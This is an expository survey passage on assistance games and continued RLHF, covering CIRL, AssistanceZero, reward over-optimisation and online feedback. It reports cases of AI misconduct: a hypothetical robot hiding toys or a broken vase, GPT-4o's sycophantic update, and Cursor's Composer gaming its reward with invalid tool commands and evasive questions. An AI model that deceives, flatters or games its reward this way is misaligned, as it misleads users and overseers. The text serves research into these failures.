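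A person can also tell a robot what she wants by doing nothing. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out optimal play in a simulated kitchen where a person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). At each step, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing. A person who ignores the robot may well begin with bread, but both recipes use bread, so the robot can't tell which dish she wants. In the optimal solution, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting uses up a turn, but the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich because she would otherwise have started with tomatoes. The pair made the right dish every time when they played this way, but failed in up to half of cases when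 the person acted as if alone.

### Planning around a hidden goal

For the robot, the game is a planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP whose agent cannot see the whole state and acts on a *belief*, a probability for each possibility. Here the hidden part is θ. After each of the person's actions, the robot revises its belief b by Bayes' rule:

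b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a^H | s, θ).

The last factor is the human model, the probability that she would act this way if θ were her goal. A common choice makes it proportional to exp(β · Q_H), where Q_H is the total reward she can expect after the action and β says how reliably she picks the better option. (The formula for comparisons in RLHF has the same form, with two clips as the options and β set to 1.)

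The choice of β strongly affects how much the robot learns from a single action. Suppose the owner's favourite drink is worth 1 to her and the other drink 0, and the robot thinks tea and coffee are equally likely to be the favourite. She makes tea. With β = 2, the probability that she prefers tea rises to 0.88. With β = 0, the robot treats her choice as random and learns nothing. With a very large β, the robot becomes almost certain that she prefers tea, even if she was half asleep when she made it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied a similar setting in the navigation task, and the robot did best when it expected a moderately reliable demonstrator. Many different goals share the same perfect path, so a demonstrator cannot show a robot that expects perfection which of those goals is hers.

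Finding the best policy for both players at once is harder, because the person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the joint problem reduces to a POMDP for a single imaginary coordinator. The coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "tomatoes if you want soup, wait if you want a sandwich". The reduced problem has only |S| · |Θ| states, and some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. The joint problem is therefore far easier than general team problems with hidden information.

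The number of possible rules is still large, |A^H| to the power |Θ|. In a kitchen with two ingredients the person has three actions, so six recipes allow 3⁶ = 729 rules, or 2,187 options per step once the robot's three actions are included. Malik and colleagues reduced this to three options per step. Since the person knows θ, her best action for each goal follows directly from the robot's plan, and the planner can discard every other rule. With three recipes, the standard method took about 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs solved six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Their method also works for a person who makes mistakes, if the mistakes follow a known formula.

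This is the best two players can do if they agree on their policies before the person learns her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call that "clearly infeasible in reality", because nobody can program the person. The practical alternative is to fix a human model, treat her as part of the robot's environment, and compute the robot's best response. How well that response works depends on how accurate the model is. In simulations with four recipes, Malik and colleagues found that the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time if the person taught the robot, even if she also made random mistakes. If she did not teach, success fell to about 70% when she was otherwise rational and about 40% when she was not. It is less certain whether real people teach robots this way. The same paper reports encouraging signs from a pilot study, which it describes as very preliminary.

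### RLHF as a game with one kind of move

RLHF is an assistance game in which the person can only compare pairs of clips. Her actions are "left" and "right", θ is the reward function behind her choices, and the robot's actions while it learns are the pairs it shows her. Chan describes the method of Christiano and colleagues this way, as an instance of his own version of the game.

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah, Freire and colleagues contrast reward learning with assistance games. In reward learning, which includes RLHF, one process estimates the reward and another acts on the estimate. In an assistance game, a single policy does both, so it can take into account how its actions affect what it will learn. Suppose the owner gets home at six. An assistive robot can spend the afternoon tidying everything it is sure about, leave the jigsaw until she is there to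 ask, and skip any question whose answer would not change its plan. It can also learn from seeing her step around the jigsaw on her way in. A robot trained on a finished reward model would instead act on its best estimate that afternoon. Shah, Freire and colleagues demonstrated such behaviour in small, purpose-built environments, which shows that the advantages exist but not how large they are in practice.

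Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that will receive no more information can act on a single estimate, because it does best by maximizing the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. Averaging several reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did, is therefore sensible once the feedback has ended. It is less useful when more feedback could arrive, because the average does not record what the robot is unsure about. Language assistants have a similar problem. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that training for highly rated single replies discourages an assistant from asking what the user meant.

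### When the person does not know her own reward

In Chan's game, neither player knows θ at the start. The person learns from the reward she sees after each step, while the robot sees only her actions.

In his tea-or-coffee example, the favourite drink is worth 1 and the other 0, each is equally likely to be the favourite, and making a drink herself lowers her reward by 0.1. If she knows her taste, the robot should let her make her own drink on the first morning and make the same one from then on. If she doesn't, her first choice is random, and because the robot copies it for ever, she gets 0.5 a day on average. She finds out at the first sip if she chose wrong, but she never makes another drink, so the robot never learns of it. She would do better with a robot that never helps, since from the second day she would make her favourite and earn 0.9 a day.

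Under the best policy, the robot makes either drink on the first morning, so that she finds out what she likes. On the second morning it lets her choose, and learns her preference from her choice. From the third morning it makes her favourite, for a reward of 1 a day. Over 15 days, the length of Chan's experiments, the expected total rewards are 7.4 for copying, 13.0 for never helping and 14.4 for the best policy.

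The best policy depends on the person. Chan also simulated someone who expects both drinks to be awful. Whichever she tries first beats her expectations, even if it is worth 0, so she never tries the other. A neural network trained to assist her served her each drink once before it let her choose. With someone who sometimes makes the wrong drink by accident, it watched for two or more mornings before it took over.

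Chan then tried a harder problem, a *bandit* with four arms. Each arm pays 1 with its own fixed, unknown probability and otherwise pays nothing. In each of 15 rounds, the robot pulls an arm itself or lets the player pull one. It never sees a payment made to the player. The best possible play earns 10.25 on average. Chan trained assistants for simulated players with different habits:

- The ε-greedy player pulls the arm with the best record 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise.
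- The win-stay-lose-shift player repeats an arm that has just paid and switches at random when it hasn't.
- The knowledge-gradient player gives an arm credit for what pulling it would teach her.
- The Thompson-sampling player draws a plausible value for each arm from her current beliefs and pulls the highest.
- The Gittins-index player follows a rule that is optimal for an endless version of the game.

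The results below are averages over 100,000 games. The last column gives the player's worst result with an assistant that Chan had trained on someone else.

| Player | Alone | With an assistant trained on this player | With the worst mismatched assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 9.19 | 9.42 | 8.99 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 8.48 | 9.94 | 9.45 |
| Knowledge-gradient | 10.17 | 10.25 | 10.11 |
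| Thompson-sampling | 9.24 | 9.38 | 9.26 |
| Gittins-index | 10.25 | 10.25 | 9.96 |

The win-stay-lose-shift player gained the most, closing about four fifths of the gap to the optimum. She follows a crude rule, staying with an arm after a reward and switching otherwise, so the assistant could infer the hidden rewards from her choices and use that information better than she did. The Gittins-index player had nothing to gain from help, and her assistant correctly learned almost never to interfere.

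The ε-greedy player's fall from 9.19 to 8.99 came from an assistant trained on the Thompson-sampling player. The drop is small, but it is about twelve times the sampling error because there were so many games. Chan remarks that players did better with help than without it in more than half of the combinations he tested, but this is true only if one counts the assistants matched to their players. Of the 16 mismatched pairs, in which the assistant had the wrong model of the player, seven did better than the player alone, seven did worse and two did equally well; the player with the worst habits, though, did better with every assistant.

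### How wrong a human model can be

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, goes further with a similar bandit, in which a person who is still learning can use her choices purely as a code to signal what she has found out. A robot that knows the code can then learn as fast as is theoretically possible. This partnership is the most efficient but also the most fragile, because it relies most heavily on a shared convention. If the robot decodes her choices with a different code, the results can be arbitrarily bad.

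The list of possible goals can be wrong too. In another of his models, a robot takes orders from a person and can outperform her only by sometimes departing from them. If the robot's set Θ leaves out something she cares about, there is a positive probability that it will act suboptimally, however long it runs. Bayes' rule only shifts probability among the goals in Θ, so if these concern only toys and vases, no amount of evidence will teach the robot that its owner also cares about her jigsaw.

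*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes an assistant that tries to increase a person's control over her surroundings instead of guessing her goal. This suits cases with too many possible goals to list. For example, a robot might clear a path across the carpet, which is useful whatever the owner has planned. However, this approach gives up the more specific help that a correct guess would allow.

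### Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft, where the goal is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. Only the person sees the blueprint. The pair earns a point for every block that either of them correctly places or breaks, and loses a point for every block placed or broken incorrectly.

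The first method tested was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy directly according to the rewards it earns. A program trained to imitate human builders stood in for the person. Alone, this program finished 70.8% of a house on average and took 200 building actions. Adding a PPO assistant with a memory barely changed these figures, and the assistant contributed 0.0% of the house.

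Laidlaw and colleagues blame noise in the reward. The reward also reflects someone else's actions, which make up half of the activity on the site, and even a sensible guess about where a block goes is often wrong. Early in training, the assistant learned that touching blocks tends to lose points, so it touched hardly any. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a training signal for choosing correct ones brought the program's actions down to 191.

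PPO has to learn what the person wants and what to do about it from the same noisy number. AssistanceZero separates the two jobs. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Search needs to know what will happen after a move and how good the result will be. Both depend here on a goal that the assistant can't see, so the network learns to predict them:

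1. From everything that has happened so far, it estimates the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house.
2. It predicts the person's next action.
3. The search uses both predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and estimate their rewards.
4. The network learns to choose the moves that the search favoured and to predict the total reward that followed.

Once a simulated game is over, the training program can compare the predicted house with the actual blueprint, block by block. Each game therefore yields hundreds of direct corrections, whereas the PPO assistant's reward gave only a noisy total. This method requires known goals to train on, and the assistant has to generalize from them to new ones.

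On houses it was not trained on, AssistanceZero built 27% of the structure. The simulated person's actions fell from 200 to 158, and the share of the house completed rose from 70.8% to 79.8%. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so extra computing during use does not explain the result.

The choice of human model again had a large effect. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, using 18 recorded sessions from five people. Models that assume people build almost optimally predicted actions poorly and built far too fast. After ten minutes, one of them had finished 99% of the house, while real people had finished 80%. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated, and it had finished only about 41% in the same time. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and reached 75%. Assistants trained with the near-optimal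 models performed worst when paired with the other human models, which repeats Chan's finding in a far larger game.

Sixteen people then tried the assistant. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with a human expert. Nobody told them which helper was which. On a scale of 1 to 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0, with margins of error between 0.3 and 0.5. People also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. In several ways it did more than copy. For example, when a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the remaining wrong ones itself.

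The study is good evidence that assistance games can work with real people on a task of some complexity, but weaker evidence that they beat other ways of training assistants. The imitation-trained assistant used for comparison learned to help from about nine recorded sessions with an expert, on top of thousands of simulated ones. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF, because raters would have had to judge single moves such as a step to the left. They note that imitation alone often comes close to RLHF in language models, but nobody has shown that the same is true of building houses.

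### How well any efficient method can play

AssistanceZero comes with no provable guarantee. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what can be guaranteed in a game of many short rounds. In each round, the person has a preference and takes an action, which the assistant sees and responds to. The preference may change from round to round, but the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. Unlike the robot in CIRL, the assistant sees the reward after each round.

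They measure success by *assistance regret*. Over T rounds, it is

α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight) − (total reward achieved).

The players have to earn at least a fraction α of the best pair's reward, so α = 1 means matching that pair. For α = 1 − 1/e, about 63%, the algorithms run in a reasonable time and the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. No efficient algorithm can guarantee this for any larger α unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

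The problem is hard because the person has many preferences but few actions with which to signal them. The assistant can attach only one response to each action. If she has ten possible actions, it can offer at most ten responses, however many preferences she has, and someone has to decide which ones. Each added response serves fewer preferences that the earlier ones missed, and these diminishing returns make 63% reachable. Finding the best set of responses may require something close to a search through every possible set. With 20 preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10³⁰ pairs of policies.

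This is a worst-case result, so an assistant could still do much better on houses, which have regular features such as straight walls. The positive half of the result requires the person to follow an algorithm too. She has to re-solve the joint problem as the rounds go by and follow the solution, which no one will do in everyday life. The assistant's algorithm is much less demanding and needs only its list of actions and the rewards.

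Average regret per round falls faster if the human and the assistant agree on a code in advance. Without one, it falls roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If they share a table that translates sequences of the human's actions into policies for the assistant, it falls with the square root, and halving it takes four times as many. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that learning is fundamentally limited if preferences can depend on earlier rounds, so their guarantee doesn't cover a person whose tastes the assistant influences.

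### What the shared reward does to deception

Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward and not on human feedback. Suppose the tidying robot can put toys in the box or push them under the sofa, and the owner judges the room from the doorway. RLHF rewards what she approves of, and the room looks tidy to her either way. In an assistance game, the reward depends on where the toys are, so the robot gains nothing by hiding them.

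That argument holds only if the reward used in training is the person's actual reward. This is true in Minecraft, where the program has the blueprint, but no program has a full specification of what a user wants from a language model. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having a second language model judge each finished conversation against a written description of the task, and they claim only that this would leave "less incentive for deception". For a coding assistant, they propose tests that the user can't see, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs that the user would miss. An assistant could still learn to satisfy the judge or the tests without meeting the user's real goal. The PPO experiments show how easily the training reward can differ from the true one. When the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, they noted that this no longer solved the game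 and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by keeping the person from building.

The argument also depends on a correct human model. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the owner minding toys under the sofa. It hides some there, and she approves of the room. If the robot assumes that she sees everything, and that she would approve with probability 0.1 if she minded and 0.9 if she didn't, the 0.8 falls to 0.31. After a second approval it is below 0.05, and the robot goes on hiding toys because its estimate of her reward favours doing so. If the robot allows for her limited view from the doorway, her approval is equally likely whether or not she minds, and the probability stays at 0.8. The robot then has reason to use the box, or to ask. RLHF normally assumes that the rater sees everything. It is itself an assistance game with a particular human model, so calling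 the problem a game does not remove the incentive to hide things. The incentive returns whenever the model is wrong about what the rater can see.

Even when both conditions hold, a shared reward does not guarantee that the robot will be honest. If the owner's θ gives enough weight to her peace of mind, the robot can increase the shared reward by hiding a broken vase from her. For the robot to be honest, θ would also have to include the value she places on being told the truth.

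## Continuing to collect feedback during and after training

In an assistance game, the owner plays until the game ends, so the robot can keep learning about her goal. The developer of a real system has to decide when to stop collecting people's feedback. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes offline, periodic and online RLHF for language models. Learning from users after release is a fourth approach.

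| Regime | What data enters | What changes | How often | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed batch | Comparisons of the starting policy's behaviour | The reward model, then the policy | Once | Developers, before release |
| Repeated rounds | Comparisons of the latest policy's behaviour, often added to the earlier ones | A new reward model and a new policy each round | Every few days or weeks | Developers between rounds; raters meet the new policy in the next round |
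| Online feedback during training | Small batches of comparisons of the current policy's behaviour | Both models, a little at a time | After every batch | Raters see changes almost at once; developers test saved versions |
| Learning from users after release | Ratings, accepted or rejected suggestions, follow-up messages | The policy in use, sometimes through a reward model | Every few hours to every few months | Automatic tests and developers before each release, then the users |

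Asghari and colleagues ran the first three on a language model with nine billion parameters and a budget of 200,000 choices between pairs of answers. The offline version collected all of them on the starting model's answers. The periodic version trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch after every 25,600 choices, and the online version adjusted both after every 64. Shorter rounds are known to work better, but retraining from scratch each round then takes a lot of computation. The online version avoids this by adjusting the existing models.

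The last column of the table cannot be inferred from the others. A rater compares two pieces of behaviour, but the developer decides whether the resulting policy is fit to use. She has one finished policy to examine in the first regime and may have several a day in the last.

### How far a policy can move before quality falls

When Ibarz and colleagues trained new Atari agents on finished reward models, predicted reward rose in some games while the true score collapsed, a failure called *over-optimisation*. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops in language models. Measuring real quality at every stage would have taken too many human judgements, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of those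 labels, optimised a policy against each one, and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

They plotted the gold score against the policy's distance from its starting point. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL = average of ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) over the new policy's answers y,

where π(y) is the probability of the answer under the new policy and π₀(y) its probability under the starting one. An unchanged policy has a KL of 0. A policy that gives only answers it has made 20 times as likely as before has a KL of ln 20, or about 3. Gao and colleagues worked with the square root, d = √KL.

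They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model itself stays the same, but it writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other way was ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain in gold score followed a different formula for each:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how much quality the policy gains at first and β how quickly the gains run out. Both depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain for a policy trained by reinforcement learning is 1.00 at a distance of 1 and peaks at 1.36 at a distance of about 2.7. The gain falls to 0.98 at a distance of 5, and at 7.4 the policy is no better than when it started. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising, so it would not show this decline.

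The best-of-n formula also held up when Gao and colleagues tested it at n = 60,000, after choosing it using only data up to n = 1,000.

Gao and colleagues also found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons and larger reward models both helped. Larger policies did not over-optimise sooner than smaller ones. The penalty that Ziegler and colleagues had introduced for drifting from the original model had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve quality at any given distance from that model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

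Leaving out the reward model does not help either. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's choices as a proxy for real quality.

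### What fresh labels repair

Two kinds of error contribute to the curve. The first is random noise. If a reward model's score is an answer's quality plus independent random error, and both vary equally, then half of any rise in score is luck, and real quality still rises, but half as fast as the score. The second is the error from the Atari games, where the policy moves on to behaviour that no rater has judged. For instance, a reward model that has learned to give longer answers higher scores still does so at lengths where the extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues expect this second kind of error to be the main cause of the downturn, and link it to β.

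Fresh labels address the second kind. If the developer splits the same total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

In the example, a single round of length 7.4 gained nothing, while four rounds of about 1.85 each would gain 5.1. Gao and colleagues calculated this gain but did not measure it. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and they note that the result must fail beyond some number of rounds. The noise also remains, because the new reward model is as noisy as the old one.

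A similar pattern appears with human labels, though in less detail. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other.

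How far the policy can move also depends on the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, with M comparisons and a permitted KL of K, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of K or of ln M, whichever is smaller. The permitted KL should therefore grow slowly, with ln M. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 8.0 to 12.6. Its square root rises by about 25%, and so does the improvement that the comparisons can support.

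The rule closely fitted the results of their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. It has also been proved in a simplified setting where the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of which answers are good, which describes a fixed batch well. The theorem does not cover continued feedback, where earlier labels shape the policy and therefore affect which answers raters see next.

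### Repeated rounds

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, were early to collect human feedback on a language assistant in repeated rounds. Paid crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with the assistant and chose between two replies at each turn. Roughly once a week, the researchers trained a new reward model and policy on the enlarged data and had the crowdworkers talk to the new policy. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies more alike, which would give the crowdworkers less to choose between, so the researchers deployed several versions at once.

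The resulting models were better, but they had also learned from about 20% more data, with improved settings. To rule out these explanations, the researchers compared two policies trained with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One learned only from the original data. The other learned from equal parts of the original data, data from an intermediate stage that used best-of-n sampling, and data from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This was only one pair of training runs, and only a third of the mixture came from the weekly rounds. Still, the test combined human raters with equal amounts of data, which most later studies do not.

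As the replies improved, they became harder to rank. The final reward model agreed with human choices 74% of the time on the original data, 70% on the intermediate data and 67% on data from the weekly rounds.

Repeating the process can also help agents that act in a simulated world. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two such rounds, starting from 55,000 recorded episodes, on the single task of building towers to a person's instructions.

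None of this established how many rounds are worth running. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated a four-round experiment many times, using small language models and a gold reward model in place of raters. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third round. Restarting each round from the original policy was safest but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

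Keeping every earlier comparison worked much better than training the reward model on the latest round alone or on a sample from all rounds. The 2017 Atari system, by contrast, kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons. Part of the reason for the difference may be that Wolf and colleagues' gold model is fixed, so an old label is as valid as a new one. But the owner whose baby has started to crawl would not want her robot to give last year's comparisons as much weight as recent ones.

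### Fresh answers with an old judge

Recent papers often call a procedure "online" when the model generates new answers during training but an existing judge scores them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual recipe for "online DPO": generate several answers from the current policy, score them with a reward model, pair the best with the worst, train on the pair and repeat. No person has to look at the new answers. One reason for leaving people out is cost. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that online methods need frequent access to a human annotator or a reward model during training.

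Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how much it helps to train a model on answers from a recent version of itself. They varied how often the model that writes the training answers was updated to match the one being trained: never (offline), every 5, 10 or 100 training steps (semi-online), or at every step (online). On a benchmark of maths problems, the starting model got 47.4% right and offline DPO raised this to 53.7%, while the semi-online and online methods all scored between 57% and 59%.

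The gap was larger on open-ended requests. On one benchmark judged by GPT-4, the starting model won 27.3% of comparisons, offline DPO won 53.2%, semi-online DPO with an update every 10 steps won 81.6%, and fully online DPO won 83.1%. Fresh answers clearly matter, though slightly stale ones are nearly as good. But a fixed program checked the maths and a fixed reward model scored the open-ended answers, so the experiment gives little evidence about fresh human judgement. If the policy learned to produce answers that the reward model overrated, nothing in the training loop would correct the reward model.

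Asghari and colleagues come closer to fully online feedback, because their reward model keeps learning from new choices. A much larger model, trained on real human feedback, made those choices in place of people. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their algorithm matched the result of offline RLHF with 200,000. This reduction came from the whole algorithm, which also uses uncertainty about the reward to choose which answers to compare, an idea that Ibarz and colleagues had dropped. Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices would match a billion offline, but this extends their curves far beyond the data. The larger model also scored the final policies, so the test could not reveal flaws in that model's own judgments.

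Online updating also introduced instability, which a steady flow of labels does not by itself prevent. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues train their policy on the estimated probability that an answer beats its rival, minus a half. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to that signal, which they call an affirmative nudge.

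### Forgetting earlier lessons

A neural network can lose earlier skills when it trains on something new, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. For example, a robot that has learned not to knock over vases may start doing so again after a month of learning how its owner wants the kitchen kept. *TMS* (2026) attributes this forgetting to training a changing model on fixed examples.

Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers written in advance. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the difference mainly to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own current answers as training data. Answers sampled at the start of each pass through the data may be recent enough to give the same benefit, much as in Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online training. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that the further a model moves from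 its starting policy on the new task, measured by KL, the more it forgets. Developers therefore have two reasons to keep this distance small, since it predicts forgetting and Gao and colleagues also used it to track over-optimisation.

These papers compare ways to teach a language model a new task. The problem is harder for a machine that learns from its users for months, because nobody curates what it learns next.

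### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that went wrong after giving users' ratings a larger role. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

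The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with changes to memory and other parts of the system, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Since several changes may have combined, we can't tell from this episode what effect the ratings would have had alone.

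For example, suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. If ratings count for 10% of the total, the frank answer wins 0.58 to 0.53. At 30%, the flattering answer wins 0.59 to 0.54.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it decided to release the update.

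The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward, so a model trained to earn approval would tend to pass. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence, but they were not quantified and could not block the release.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night, they tried to limit the harm by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

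In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it also committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good.

Collecting more feedback had not increased oversight. The people who gave ratings helped shape the model, but each saw only their own conversations. None of them could see the combined effect of everyone's ratings or decide whether to release the resulting model. Oversight came from the staff who watched the model in use, since they had the authority to withdraw it and an earlier version to restore.

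### Coding assistants that learn from live use

A programmer can run the code an assistant writes, so her reaction is more informative than a chat user's approval. Two accounts from Cursor, which makes a code editor, describe products that learn from such reactions. Neither account includes outside checks.

The first product, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

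0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model gains by making it only when p is above 25%. The reward used in practice also takes account of the suggestion's size, among other things.

Cursor's training method needs data from the current policy, so each new version has to go out to users before the next update. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and colleagues report that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions and that users accept them 28% more often. The update uses people's reactions directly, without a reward model, but someone still has to decide what counts as a reaction. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which gives an open-source example inspired by Cursor's method, treats a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within 10 seconds, even though she may still be reading it.

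Cursor's second product, Composer, carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe updating the model as often as every five hours. They turn users' responses into rewards, adjust the model, run automatic tests on it and release it if it has not become significantly worse. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

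Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its training. The system originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid tool command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty for failing. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the developers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

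In an assistance game, a question is valuable because the answer helps the robot serve its owner. Composer's questions looked equally cooperative, but the reward had made them a way to avoid being judged. An observer could not distinguish the two kinds of question by reading a single conversation.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating riskier but also harder to get away with, because real users with work to do notice when a model fails them. If the reward captures what users want, they write, a higher reward by definition means a better model. The GPT-4o update shows how much their argument depends on this condition, since many real users liked the updated model despite its flaws.

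GitHub uses similar measures of success for Copilot, a rival assistant. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more characters that users accepted and kept. Counting what users keep is the better measure because it excludes text they accept but later delete.

### Learning from conversations

Chat users give feedback in their follow-up messages, more often to ask for a better response than to express satisfaction. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the messages in a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% repeated a request with feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail, and only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were repeated requests with feedback.

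Researchers at Meta tested two methods. In the first, when a user complains about an answer in a follow-up message, a model rewrites the answer in light of the complaint, and the rewrite and the original form a preference pair. For requests with no follow-up, the second method samples 64 answers, and a reward model picks the best and worst using a profile of the user's tastes, which a language model writes from the user's past conversations. Both methods beat the baselines at personalisation and following instructions.

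Jin and colleagues trained on stored logs that they had altered. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, they kept only the users' messages and had another model, Llama, write new replies. A user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer therefore became feedback on an answer the user had never seen. They filtered out the worst pairs, but used a model for this too.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a model keeps learning from users' reactions for weeks. A small language model worked through 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. The study followed 127 of these runs, called "lives", some lasting a simulated year. When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then declined. Kongsilp also tested a separate, frozen model that judged the work by reading the user's reaction. One version of this judge mistook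 polite thanks for success, and three of its five lives collapsed after the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five lives stayed close to the best achievable result for two weeks, then declined to the level of self-judging by day 60 because clear verdicts were scarce.

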